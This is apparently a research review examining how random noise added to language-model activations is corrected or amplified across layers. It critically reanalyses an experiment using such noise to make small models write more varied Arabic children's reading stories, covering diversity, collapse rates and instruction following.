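Other experiments used larger and less random changes, and also found that activations drift back. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) replaced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B with artificial vectors from a grid spanning the two directions in which the stream varies most, then tracked it through the next layers. The stream tended to return towards its normal course, as if to an attractor, after replacements at layer 7, 15 or 23. The results varied widely after replacements at layer 0, and were worse still at layer 31, the last layer.

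The poor recovery from layer 0 fits the early amplification that Jing and colleagues found. Recovery fails at layer 31 because almost no layers remain to correct the error. Fernando and Guitchounts followed only one sentence and judged recovery in only two dimensions. They caution that their replacements may not represent subtler changes, and suggest testing noise in future work.

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026, first released in December 2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the same model's residual stream. Over the following layers, the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed streams narrowed, and the component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

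The disturbance can have a lasting effect despite this decay. In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one it was. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. Attention had evidently carried information about the disturbance to the end of the prompt before the original trace faded. The same could happen with noise added to a story's activations. A later block may remove most of the noise from one token's stream after attention has already carried its effects to other tokens through the altered keys and values.

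### Random pushes and the finished text

Distances between activations do not show whether a reader would notice a change in the text. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, provide a rare check on actual text, as a control in a study of how a model represents its assistant persona and other characters. They drew 50 random directions at each of three layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 34-layer model, and scaled them to match the activations of real features. They both added and subtracted each direction at every token position, generating 72 short texts per direction. The prompts asked about the assistant's identity, assigned a role, or requested a story. Another language model judged whether the texts had changed in some common way.

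Each of the six groups of texts combined one kind of prompt with one sign of the push, positive or negative. A direction passed if, in at least two groups, the change appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts. Of the directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no distinct effect that held across at least four groups.

| Layer | Random directions that passed, of 50 | Of these, no consistent effect | Consistent effect, of 50 | Real features that passed but had no consistent effect |
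|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 25 (69%) | 11 | 26% |
| 17 | 30 | 23 (77%) | 7 | 26% |
| 22 | 20 | 17 (85%) | 3 | 21% |

Unlike some real features, no random direction brought out the assistant persona or its typical traits. The random directions that had a consistent effect mostly changed formatting or grammar, or gave the text a mood such as "melancholic".

Random directions thus rarely act like a coherent instruction, although most of them visibly changed the text at layer 9. Activation noise should steer even less, because Danilov and colleagues kept each direction fixed for a whole text, while the noise in the story experiment changes at every block and every token, so it cannot keep pushing a story towards melancholy. Any lasting effect has to come through the words the model has already chosen and the vectors it has stored for them.

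### Noise in every layer at once

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the story experiment by disturbing every layer. They added noise to the output of both the attention and feed-forward parts, but only at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. They then asked the models which of two sentences they had altered. At suitable noise levels, all eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Two Qwen models could also distinguish noise from dropout, which sets random entries to zero, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

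The localisation study's control questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals, are more useful here. The noise was raised until a model's accuracy on them fell below 95%. This gives two limits for each model, the largest noise that made no difference to the localisation task and the largest that left simple comprehension intact. The upper limit was only 1.9 to 4.4 times the lower one. Measured as the standard deviation of the noise, the limits were 0.003 and 0.010 for Llama3.1-8B, and 0.10 and 0.22 for Qwen3-32B.

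The range between noise with no detectable effect and noise that damages comprehension is therefore narrow, at least when the noise is added to the text a question refers to. The upper limit of this range varies from 0.004 to 0.27 between models, a factor of almost 70, which supports scaling the noise to each model's activations. Fornasiere and colleagues give these sizes in absolute units, so converting them to relative doses requires each model's activation sizes.

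In another test, adding noise to only the first third of the layers gave slightly better localisation than adding it to all of them. If the same holds during generation, a user could add noise only to early layers and keep much of its effect.

### Three sizes of noise

Together these results suggest how activation noise could produce varied but usable text. Later layers correct small noise, or at least respond to it weakly, so the output stays the same. Moderate noise shifts the model to another plausible continuation. Large noise pushes the activations outside the range later layers can handle, and the text breaks down.

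The first part has the most support, with the reservation about early layers. The last part is almost certain, because noise that overwhelms the activation must also obscure the information in it. The failures on simple comprehension questions are early signs of this damage.

Evidence for the middle part comes mainly from pushes in chosen directions. Janiak and colleagues blended activations towards the activation of another real prompt, so the endpoint was bound to be sensible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced coherent text about poverty by rotating activations 30 degrees along the wealth direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes distinct basins that draw activations in, and reports that steering moves activations from one basin to another. A model was more likely to switch to the intended language when the strength of the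 push was adjusted so that activations crossed between basins than when it was fixed. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to point towards a basin.

Variety may not require crossing between regions. At many points in a story, several words are almost equally likely, so a slight change in their scores can reverse their order. In the earlier example, noise that lowers the score of "key" from 2 to 1.4 and raises that of "kitten" from 1 to 1.6 makes "kitten" the greedy choice. The model then continues the story from "kitten", an ordinary word with an ordinary embedding.

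If noise works by pushing the model across boundaries, variety should stay low and then rise sharply as the noise increases. If it works by reordering close candidates, variety should rise gradually, starting from the smallest amounts of noise. Khalid and colleagues used a single scaling factor, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms.

### How far the probes reach

The account also has to hold at the dose used for stories, and the probes were very different from that setting.

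| Experiment | Where the disturbance goes | Size | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Usually layer 2, last token, one pass | A range of rotations | The stream near the last layer |
| Jing and colleagues | One layer at a time, one pass | 0.01 and 0.0001 of the activation | Relative drift at each later layer |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Every layer, one sentence of the prompt | Absolute, set for each model | Answers to short questions |
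| Khalid and colleagues | Every block, every answer token after the first | 0.175 of the median activation size | Whole stories |

The calibrated dose of 0.175 is 17.5 times the larger dose in Jing and colleagues' probe. The true ratio may be smaller, because their formula scales the noise to all the tokens' activations together, and LLaMA-2-7B's extreme first token inflates that total. Their 1% dose would be about 3% for an ordinary token in a 2,048-token text, using the RMS values from the earlier calibration example (41 for the first token and 0.3 for the rest). The noise in the story experiment would still be more than five times as large.

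Repetition across blocks matters as much as size. Suppose each block multiplies the noise already in the stream, relative to the activation, by a factor *g*, and then receives a fresh dose of 0.175. After thirty blocks the total is

$$0.175 \times \sqrt{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{58}}$$

With *g* = 1, the total is 0.96, as before. If each block removes 10% of the accumulated noise, the total is 0.40, a rotation of about 22 degrees. If each block amplifies it by 5%, the total is 2.3, so the noise is more than twice as long as the activation. A modest difference in *g* could therefore determine whether the text stays coherent, but the probes provide no value of *g* at this dose.

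Noise can also build up across layers even if each block absorbs some of it. Jing and colleagues make this point about pruning, where every layer adds its own error and the total rises with depth, although later layers absorb part of each error. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) measured this build-up directly in a vision transformer, with noise added each time a block read the stream. Variation compounded with depth, and earlier blocks contributed a much larger share of it in the streams for image patches than in the stream that summarises the whole image.

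Repeated noise may also weaken the correction. Plateaus surround activations that real text produces, and after the first noisy block the activation is no longer one of these. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations assembled from learned features. An activation that noise has rotated by 10 degrees is much closer to a real one than those were, so later layers may still correct some of the noise added to it. But they probably correct less of the second and third additions than of the single addition in a probing experiment.

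A probe with 30 prompts will most likely miss a serious mistake that noise causes at one token in a thousand, but such mistakes add up over many stories. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that later layers partly repair some early disturbances, but states that its single-pass test does not measure control over longer behaviour.

The probes therefore support the three-part account only by extrapolation at the dose used for stories. There is an indirect hint that later blocks did not amplify the noise at that dose. If thirty blocks had amplified the residual-stream noise, generation would probably have collapsed, and it did not. A direct test would record the residual stream with and without noise while a model processes the same story, and measure how much of each block's noise remains after the last block.

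## The direct test: five small models writing Arabic stories

The Early Grade Reading Assessment is a widely used test in which a young child reads a short passage and answers questions about it. A child who recognises the plot can answer without reading carefully, so test makers need many different but equally simple passages. Writing them by hand takes time and expertise, and schools with little money are more likely to run a small language model than a large one. Khalid and colleagues therefore tested whether activation noise could make small models' stories more varied without making them worse.

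### How the experiment worked

The five models have at most 9 billion parameters each. Jais 8B was trained from scratch on Arabic and English text. ALLaM 7B and AceGPT 8B are Arabic adaptations of LLaMA, Fanar 9B has a tokeniser designed around Arabic word structure, and Phi-4-mini is a compact multilingual model trained on less Arabic. Every model received the same Arabic prompt, which has more than a dozen requirements besides the 60-word limit and the three-part plot, such as a very easy first sentence and character names that rarely appear in schoolbooks.

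Each of the five models wrote 50 stories under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,750. The baseline is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Two conditions raise the temperature to 1.8, one with top-k truncation at 40 tokens and the other with top-p at 0.9. The other four, apparently run at the baseline's temperature, use embedding noise, attention-output noise, attention-scaled noise and residual-stream noise. In all four, the noise fades as the story goes on.

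To calibrate the noise, Khalid and colleagues measured activation sizes only while the models were writing, and skipped the first and last blocks, so huge values at the start of the prompt could not inflate σ. But they describe averaging each activation over its coordinates before squaring, which would let positive and negative values cancel and make σ far smaller than 0.175 of a typical activation. They probably averaged the squares, as the usual definition of RMS requires, but this isn't certain from their description.

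For each of the 50 stories, the random seed is the same in every condition. But two runs with the same seed stay aligned only until they pick different tokens. After that, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities, and the stories differ partly by chance. Khalid and colleagues' claim that any difference between conditions must come from the noise, and not from luck in sampling, is therefore too strong.

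The Vendi score, computed from embeddings by the multilingual model BGE-M3, measured variety of meaning. GPT-5.3 judged quality, reading the stories in batches of ten that mixed the conditions. The reported quality score is described as the average of four ratings out of ten, but the judge's instructions include only three: readability, logic, and a combined rating for grammar and language. The judge also decided whether each story had collapsed.

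### Which conditions broke the models

The table gives the share of each set of 50 stories that the judge marked as collapsed.

| Condition | ALLaM 7B | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | Jais 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.8, top-k | 0% | 84% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| T = 1.8, top-p | 4% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Embedding noise | 22% | 0% | 22% | 2% | 100% |
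| Attention-output noise | 28% | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| Attention-scaled noise | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual-stream noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Residual-stream noise caused no collapses in 250 stories, 50 from each of the five models. With 95% confidence, this puts the average collapse rate across the models below about 1.2%, though the rate for any one model could still be as high as about 6%. This is the firmest result in the experiment, and it addresses the worry that noise at every block might build up until the text falls apart, at least for this dose and decay schedule.

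High temperature caused many of AceGPT's and Phi-4-mini's stories to collapse, but almost none of the other three models' stories. Activation noise affected the models differently. AceGPT lost more than 80% of its stories to high temperature but none to any kind of noise, while ALLaM and Fanar lost between a fifth and a third of their stories to embedding noise and attention-output noise. A model's tolerance for random word choice is evidently a poor guide to its tolerance for noise inside the network.

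Khalid and colleagues left out any condition with a collapse rate of 40% or more when they compared variety and compliance. They also told the judge to give a collapsed story zero for everything else, but the published averages cannot all follow that rule. If 34% of Fanar's stories under attention-output noise had scored zero, an average of 4.77 would require a standard deviation of at least 3.4, but the reported figure is 2.76. AceGPT's average of 0.42 out of ten at high temperature, however, is hard to explain without many zeros. Quality averages for the conditions with many collapses are therefore not comparable with each other. This problem does not affect the comparison between the baseline and residual-stream noise, because only one story in those ten sets collapsed.

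### What residual-stream noise changed

The next table compares the baseline with residual-stream noise. "Variety of wording" is one minus the average Self-BLEU. The last column divides each change in quality by its standard error, which is how much such a difference typically varies by chance. These values were calculated for this report from the published averages and standard deviations. A value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual if the noise had no effect.

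| Model | Vendi score | Variety of wording | Quality | Quality change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 7.23 → 7.30 | +0.4 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.78 → 5.11 | −2.2 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 7.97 → 8.33 | +2.6 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 0.76 → 0.93 | 8.08 → 6.97 | −4.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 4.64 → 3.67 | −4.2 |

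The Vendi score rose in all five models, from 2% in Fanar to 51% in Jais. Quality rose in two models and fell in three. Only ALLaM's stories became clearly more varied without losing quality. Fanar's stories improved slightly but hardly became more varied.

ALLaM and Jais repeated themselves most at baseline, and they were the only models whose wording became more varied with noise. The other three already scored about 0.94 or 0.95 for variety of wording and stayed there. Noise seems to help most when a model keeps repeating a few stock stories. This is plausible, but with only five models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

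Jais had the highest baseline quality of the five models and lost the most points under noise. This conflicts with Khalid and colleagues' conclusion that baseline quality strongly predicts how well a model tolerates noise. They group Jais with the weaker models that lost more quality in exchange for variety. Without Jais, their rule fits the data reasonably well, since ALLaM and Fanar kept their quality better than AceGPT and Phi-4-mini did.

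Khalid and colleagues also conclude that residual-stream noise and attention-scaled noise are the only methods that consistently improve diversity without compromising quality. But their tests give different results for the fall in quality on Jais. An analysis of variance, which compares the averages of all conditions, did not find it significant (p = 0.087), while a rank-based test, which compares the order of the scores, did (p = 0.002). The averages and standard deviations support the rank-based result, because they put the gap at nearly five standard errors, which chance alone would almost never produce. By the same calculation, the fall on Phi-4-mini looks almost as solid, though the rank-based test did not find it significant and Khalid and colleagues don't treat it as significant when they discuss that test. They describe the loss on Jais as a trade-off for the largest gain in variety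 in the experiment, which is fairer than their conclusion.

Lower quality also makes a higher Vendi score harder to interpret, because stories can differ in their plots or in their flaws, and the score counts both. Phi-4-mini had the highest Vendi score at baseline and the worst stories, while Jais had the lowest score and the best stories. A test maker would want to know how varied the usable stories are, so it would help to discard stories below some quality threshold and compute the Vendi score on equal numbers of the rest.

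### How much of the variety could be chance

The Vendi score describes a whole set of stories, so each condition yields one number. Khalid and colleagues give no error bars for it and ran no significance test, on the grounds that there are no per-story values to compare. This matters little for Jais but a great deal for Fanar. If every pair of stories in a set were equally similar, the rise in Jais's score would correspond to a fall in similarity from about 0.74 to 0.65, and the rise in Fanar's to a fall of about 0.004. A second set of 50 baseline stories from Fanar might well differ from the first by more than that.

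The score also depends on sample size. Friedman and Dieng point out that a sample tends to underestimate the underlying diversity, and that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many stories. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), scores for sets of images were still rising at 20,000 images, though this is an extreme case because the paper used a Gaussian measure of similarity. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that scores settle at practical sample sizes if the similarity measure works in a limited number of dimensions, as cosine similarity between text embeddings does. But BGE-M3's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so 50 stories may still be too few.

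This downward bias probably does not create the gains. All the conditions have 50 stories, and the bias is usually larger for more varied sets, so it would tend to hide part of a real gain. Random variation between samples is the bigger concern. If noise made no difference, the chance of all five scores rising would be 1 in 32. The agreement among the models is therefore decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but almost none for its size in any one model.

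Error bars would have taken little compute, since the stories are at most 60 words long and the models are small enough to write thousands of them in a few hours. Rerunning every condition with several new sets of seeds would show how much the score varies by chance. Resampling the existing stories would work less well, because the usual method draws some stories more than once, and duplicates lower the Vendi score.

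### Was high temperature a fair rival?

On ALLaM and Fanar, raising the temperature to 1.8 did much more harm than residual-stream noise. ALLaM's quality fell from 7.23 to about 5, and Fanar's from 7.97 to 4.32 with top-k and 3.67 with top-p. High temperature also raised the stories' reading level, a serious fault in a test for beginners.

Jais is the exception, and it is also the model that most needed help.

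| Jais 8B | Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.71 | 8.08 |
| T = 1.8, top-k | 6.37 | 8.18 |
| T = 1.8, top-p | 5.87 | 7.95 |
| Residual-stream noise | 7.09 | 6.97 |

High temperature with top-k achieved 70% of the gain in variety that noise did, with no loss of quality. Whether noise is better depends on how much quality a user would give up for the remaining 30%. The test used only one noise strength, so it can't show whether a smaller dose would have matched high temperature on both measures or done worse on both.

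The temperature of 1.8 weakens the other comparisons too. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models with different samplers at increasing temperatures. At a temperature of 1, top-p with *p* = 0.9 typically left 2 tokens to choose from. At a temperature of 2, it left about 90,000, most of the vocabulary. In a separate test with eight models writing 8,000-token texts, every top-p setting scored below 1.5 out of 10 for quality by a temperature of 1.6. Top-k keeps the same 40 or 50 candidates as the temperature rises, but the least likely of them are chosen more often. With top-k at a temperature of 1.5, judges rated even the openings of long stories at 3.2, against about 5 at a temperature of 1.

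Errors have less room to accumulate in a 60-word story, which may be why three of the Arabic models still produced usable stories at a temperature of 1.8. Still, both comparison conditions use samplers that are known to break down at high temperatures, and 1.8 is well into that range. Some other samplers hold up much better. Roush and colleagues found that top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest, lost almost no quality at a temperature of 2. However, it usually keeps only one or two tokens, and they measured quality and task success, so their result does not show that it would produce varied stories.

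The story experiment tested no temperatures between 1.0 and 1.8, the range a sensible user would try first. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) gives an idea of what happens there. It tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and a multiple-choice exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam and the other seven lost at most 10. The fragile models mostly rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, rather than giving more wrong answers. This is close to what the Arabic study calls collapse.

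La Rosa also found that training after the initial stage changes how fragile a model is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share the same base model, but Hermes lost only half as much on the exam. The contrast between AceGPT and ALLaM at 1.8 is therefore not very surprising, even though both derive from LLaMA. More important for the Arabic study, truncation undid most of the damage at 1.3. In each fragile model tested with the full set of samplers, the best sampler brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. AceGPT and Phi-4-mini might have been usable at 1.3 with top-k or top-p. La Rosa did not measure variety, so the results don't show whether the two models would also have written more varied stories.

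*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) includes the kind of temperature sweep that is missing here. Llama 3 8B designed molecules under a constraint at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Diversity rose almost steadily over the whole range, while the share of valid molecules and the share that met the constraint dropped noticeably only at 1.25 and 1.5. If Arabic stories behave similarly, the best temperature for them is lower than any that Khalid and colleagues compared with noise.

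A fair comparison would test each model at several temperatures and several noise strengths, then plot quality against variety for both methods. Noise would be the better method if its stories were of higher quality than equally varied stories produced by high temperature. The published experiment tested only one noise strength and two sampling settings at a single temperature. Residual-stream noise did better than a temperature of 1.8 with ordinary truncation on four of the five models, but this doesn't show that noise is better than temperature in general.

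### Was it the place or the dose?

Khalid and colleagues attribute the differences between the four kinds of noise mainly to where each one enters the model. They argue that embedding noise failed on Phi-4-mini because the model had limited Arabic training, which left its embeddings for Arabic tokens poorly organised. Noise added to the embeddings passes through every later layer, they say, so the model cannot compensate for it.

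Some evidence supports this. In the probing experiments, Jing and colleagues found that noise from early layers tends to grow, and Fernando and Guitchounts found poor recovery when they replaced the activation at layer 0. But it is odd to argue that the model has no opportunity to compensate, because noise that enters early has the most layers after it that could correct it. Residual-stream noise added after the second block passes through nearly as many layers, and it caused no collapses.

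The size of the noise may be a simpler explanation. Khalid and colleagues give a formula for the size of residual-stream noise, but they don't define the separate σ they name for embedding noise. If they scaled it to the embeddings themselves, a factor of 0.175 would rotate each token's embedding once, by about 10 degrees, and 100% collapse would suggest that embeddings are a strikingly sensitive place to add noise. If they used the σ from the residual stream, the noise could easily be much larger than the embedding, because the stream usually grows as it passes through the blocks. For example, if an embedding were one twentieth the size of the median block output, the noise would be 3.5 times as large as the embedding and would rotate it by 74 degrees.

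Khalid and colleagues report that nearly every Phi-4-mini story still collapsed when they lowered the factor below 0.175, but they don't report how far they lowered it. In the example above, a factor of 0.05 would still make the noise as large as the embedding. The wide spread in collapse rates across models also fits the dose explanation. None of AceGPT's 50 stories under embedding noise collapsed, and only one of Jais's did, so adding noise to the embeddings does not always cause collapse. Models differ in how large their embeddings are compared with their later activations, and that ratio alone could produce collapse rates from 0% to 100%. Differences in how well each model represents Arabic could also produce that range.

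Two extra conditions would separate the explanations. One would scale the noise to each model's embeddings, to test whether Phi-4-mini still collapses. The other would add noise to the residual stream after the first block only, at the same relative strength, so that the noise enters one block later and almost nothing else changes.

The attention results have the same weakness, because Khalid and colleagues do not define σ for attention-output noise either. If they scaled the noise to the attention output, which is normally smaller than the residual stream, it should have done less harm than residual-stream noise, but it did more. Stronger noise could therefore explain why 28% of ALLaM's stories and 34% of Fanar's collapsed.

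Scaling the noise by attention cut those rates to 0% and 2%. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the noise. Despite its name, attention entropy noise injection multiplies the noise by the largest attention weight in each head, averaged over the heads, rather than by an entropy. This number is below 1 unless every head attends to a single token, so the method almost always adds less noise than the plain version with the same σ. If the average multiplier is 0.4, for example, the noise is 60% smaller, and that alone could explain the lower rates.

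The diversity results support the same conclusion. On ALLaM, plain attention-output noise raised the Vendi score from 7.14 to 9.51 but lowered quality to 2.55. Attention-scaled noise raised the score only to 7.19, with quality at 6.73. On Fanar, attention-scaled noise lowered the Vendi score from 8.47 to 8.10 and quality from 7.97 to 6.39, which contradicts the claim that it consistently improves diversity. Showing that timing matters would require a control with plain noise of the same average strength.

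### The judge and the prompt

Khalid and colleagues discuss only one limitation under that heading, their use of a language model as judge. Such judges tend to give higher scores to longer texts and to texts that resemble their own writing, and they may rate a story highly just because the others in the batch are worse. Mixing the conditions within each batch spreads this last effect across them but does not remove it. A story with small flaws may score well beside several that have collapsed, which could shrink the measured difference between the baseline and residual-stream noise.

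The judge also has no information about the children who will take the test, and it lacks a native speaker's sense of which Arabic words suit a six-year-old. Khalid and colleagues therefore advise caution with its scores and recommend that Arabic literacy teachers check them. No human rated any of the stories. Teachers' ratings would matter most for Jais, because they could show whether the fall from 8.08 to 6.97 means slightly clumsier sentences or stories that a teacher would reject.

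All 1,750 stories come from the same unusually restrictive prompt. It fixes the length, structure, tense and number of characters, so the models can vary little besides the setting and the problem to solve. With a looser prompt, noise might increase variety more, or it might add nothing because the stories already vary enough without it, as seems to have happened with AceGPT's wording. The results also don't show whether a model that recovers from noise over 60 words can keep a plot consistent over 2,000.

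## Do models still follow instructions under noise?

Khalid and colleagues counted how many of the seven constraints each story broke. A program checked three of the constraints, and the GPT-5.3 judge checked the other four.

### Broken constraints in the Arabic stories

The table compares ordinary sampling with residual-stream noise. The intervals come from the published averages and standard deviations.

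| Model | Broken constraints per story | Total over 50 stories | Change per story (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 3.38 → 3.40 | 169 → 170 | +0.02 (−0.29 to +0.33) |
| AceGPT 8B | 3.08 → 3.10 | 154 → 155 | +0.02 (−0.36 to +0.40) |
| Fanar 9B | 2.86 → 2.90 | 143 → 145 | +0.04 (−0.17 to +0.25) |
| Jais 8B | 2.74 → 3.20 | 137 → 160 | +0.46 (+0.07 to +0.85) |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.16 → 3.94 | 158 → 197 | +0.78 (+0.29 to +1.27) |

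The average number of broken constraints per story rose for all five models. ALLaM, AceGPT and Fanar each broke only one or two more across 50 stories, while Jais broke 23 more and Phi-4-mini broke 39 more. Jais and Phi-4-mini account for 94% of the total increase. Averaged over the five models, the increase is 0.26 per story, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.43, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

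Khalid and colleagues describe the effect on constraint following as minimal. That is fair for three of the five models, but Phi-4-mini broke about a quarter more constraints than it did without noise, and the increase was significant in their own test. They defend the result by noting that embedding noise, attention-output noise and both high-temperature settings each made at least 40% of Phi-4-mini's stories collapse. But users could also choose to add no noise, and Phi-4-mini had the least to gain from it because it already wrote the most varied stories of the five models.

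### What fifty stories can detect

A non-significant result is only reassuring if the test could have found a real cost. With 50 stories in each set and a standard deviation near 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.56 broken constraints per story, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Detecting a rise of 0.2 would take about 390 stories per condition.

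The rise in Jais is below that threshold. If noise really makes Jais violate 0.46 more constraints per story, a simple test on 50 stories would miss the effect more than a third of the time. Khalid and colleagues first tested all seven conditions together and compared pairs only if that result was significant. It was not significant for Jais (p = 0.08) or AceGPT (p = 0.19), so they compared violations under residual-stream noise with the baseline in only three models, and found a significant rise in one. A simple two-sample test on Jais's averages gives p ≈ 0.02, but correcting for six comparisons with the same baseline would raise that above 0.05.

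The other conditions make it more likely that Jais's loss of compliance is real. All six raised its count, to between 3.18 and 3.46. They average 0.51 above the baseline, about 3.5 standard errors, so the increase probably isn't due to an unusually compliant set of baseline stories. Khalid and colleagues suggest that Jais has overfitted to this task's format and so writes valid but repetitive stories. If they are right, any method that moves Jais away from its stock story may make it somewhat less compliant.

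### Other noise, high temperature and reading level

The next table gives the average number of broken constraints for each condition where fewer than 40% of stories collapsed. The number in brackets is the school grade the judge most often assigned to the stories. The reading test is meant for grades 1 to 3.

| Condition | ALLaM 7B | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | Jais 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
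| Baseline | 3.38 (3) | 3.08 (4) | 2.86 (3) | 2.74 (2) | 3.16 (4) |
| T = 1.8, top-k | 4.40 (6) | – | 3.48 (5) | 3.18 (2) | – |
| T = 1.8, top-p | 4.10 (5) | – | 3.83 (6) | 3.18 (2) | – |
| Embedding noise | 4.92 (0) | 3.54 (3) | 4.42 (0) | 3.46 (2) | – |
| Attention-output noise | 5.36 (0) | 3.12 (3) | 3.54 (0) | 3.18 (2) | – |
| Attention-scaled noise | 3.22 (3) | 3.14 (4) | 3.32 (3) | 3.32 (2) | 3.96 (3) |
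| Residual-stream noise | 3.40 (3) | 3.10 (4) | 2.90 (3) | 3.20 (2) | 3.94 (5) |

ALLaM and Fanar broke 0.6 to 1.0 more constraints per story at a temperature of 1.8, but almost no extra ones with residual-stream noise. On Jais, the two methods had the same effect on compliance. Overall, residual-stream noise harmed compliance less, at least compared with this extreme temperature.

Some of the large increases in broken constraints under embedding and attention-output noise reflect collapse, which is already counted separately. The judge was instructed to give collapsed stories zero for everything, and a story scored this way fails all four judged constraints. If Fanar's 17 collapsed stories under attention-output noise broke about five constraints each, the other 33 were no worse than the baseline. But collapse alone cannot explain ALLaM's average of 5.36 broken constraints per story. Even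 if its 14 collapsed stories broke all seven constraints, the other 36 must have broken at least 4.7 on average.

Residual-stream noise left the most common grade unchanged in four models and raised it from 4 to 5 in Phi-4-mini. High temperature raised it by two or three grades in ALLaM and Fanar. The most common grade is a crude measure, because a few stories can change it. A grade of 0 is supposed to mean that the output was mostly unreadable, but in the sets where 0 was the most common grade, only 22% to 34% of the stories collapsed.

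Khalid and colleagues also used a readability formula for Arabic, in which higher scores mean easier text. Residual-stream noise changed the average score by between −2.7 and +6.4 points. High temperature lowered Fanar's score from 79 to about 53, and the judge also rated those stories harder. High temperature with top-p raised ALLaM's score from 70 to 77, but the judge rated those stories harder, at grade 5 instead of grade 3.

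The same scores provide a rough check on the judge's collapse counts. ALLaM's 50 stories under attention-scaled noise average 39.8, with a standard deviation of 211.5. One story near −1,440 and 49 near 70 would produce almost exactly those figures, so the judge probably missed one badly broken text when it marked none of the stories as collapsed. Under residual-stream noise, the standard deviations are only 5 to 12, so no story scored that far from the rest. This gives some independent support to the claim that none collapsed.

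### Why this is a weak test of compliance

Without noise, the five models already broke about three of the seven constraints in an average story. If a model always breaks a constraint, noise cannot make it break that constraint more often. Fanar may have broken much the same constraints in nearly every story, which would leave perhaps four that noise could affect. In its baseline stories, the number of broken constraints had a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with about 1.3 if Fanar had broken each constraint independently and equally often.

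The count would also stay steady if constraints trade off against each other, as two in the prompt do. The story must include both a boy and a girl but may use only one proper name. Naming both children breaks the name limit, and writing about only one child fails the gender requirement, so a story can meet both constraints only by leaving one of the children unnamed. Noise could make a model break one constraint more often and another less often without changing its score, and the published results would not show this because they give only totals.

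Very few stories can have met all seven constraints. Even for Jais, the most compliant model at baseline, a perfect story would be almost three standard deviations better than average. A test maker who discarded every story that broke a constraint would have almost none left, with or without noise.

Noise could reduce compliance more in a model that normally meets nearly every requirement, but such a model may also be more robust. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of errors caused by storing a model's numbers less precisely, found that larger models amplify these errors less as they pass through the layers. The results from five small models may therefore overstate the harm to large ones, or understate it for anyone who needs near-perfect compliance.

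### Where the claim of harm comes from

Khalid and colleagues state that activation noise systematically harms instruction and constraint following, although they report little damage from their own method. They give this harm as the reason for letting the noise fade during a story. Their source is a May 2025 paper by Shahani and colleagues, who report in the abstract that noise weakened safety refusals and left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. The abstract does not mention a test of ordinary instructions. Refusing a harmful request may depend on quite different computations from staying under 60 words, so the citation does not establish the general claim.

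Searches found no published test that ran IFEval while adding random noise to a model's activations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports the closest test found, which rounded the stored keys and values of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to save memory. The strict pass rate on IFEval fell by about 10 percentage points with 8 bits per number, and to 16.82% with 6 bits.

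Rounding the cache also alters the stored entries for the prompt, which Khalid and colleagues left clean in the story experiment. A few very large values can make the rounding much coarser for all the others, so rounding errors are not independent random noise. The rounding result shows that disturbing a model's internal state can ruin its compliance, but it can't be used to estimate how much compliance would be lost at a noise setting of 0.175.

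### Evidence from pushes in random and chosen directions

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, and researchers sometimes use random vectors for comparison. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) added a fixed random direction after every block, with a small component setting its strength from the context. They trained this component for one task and tested the model on eleven, including general instructions, translation and summarising. Across four models and three training targets, average accuracy fell by 8 to 33 percentage points.

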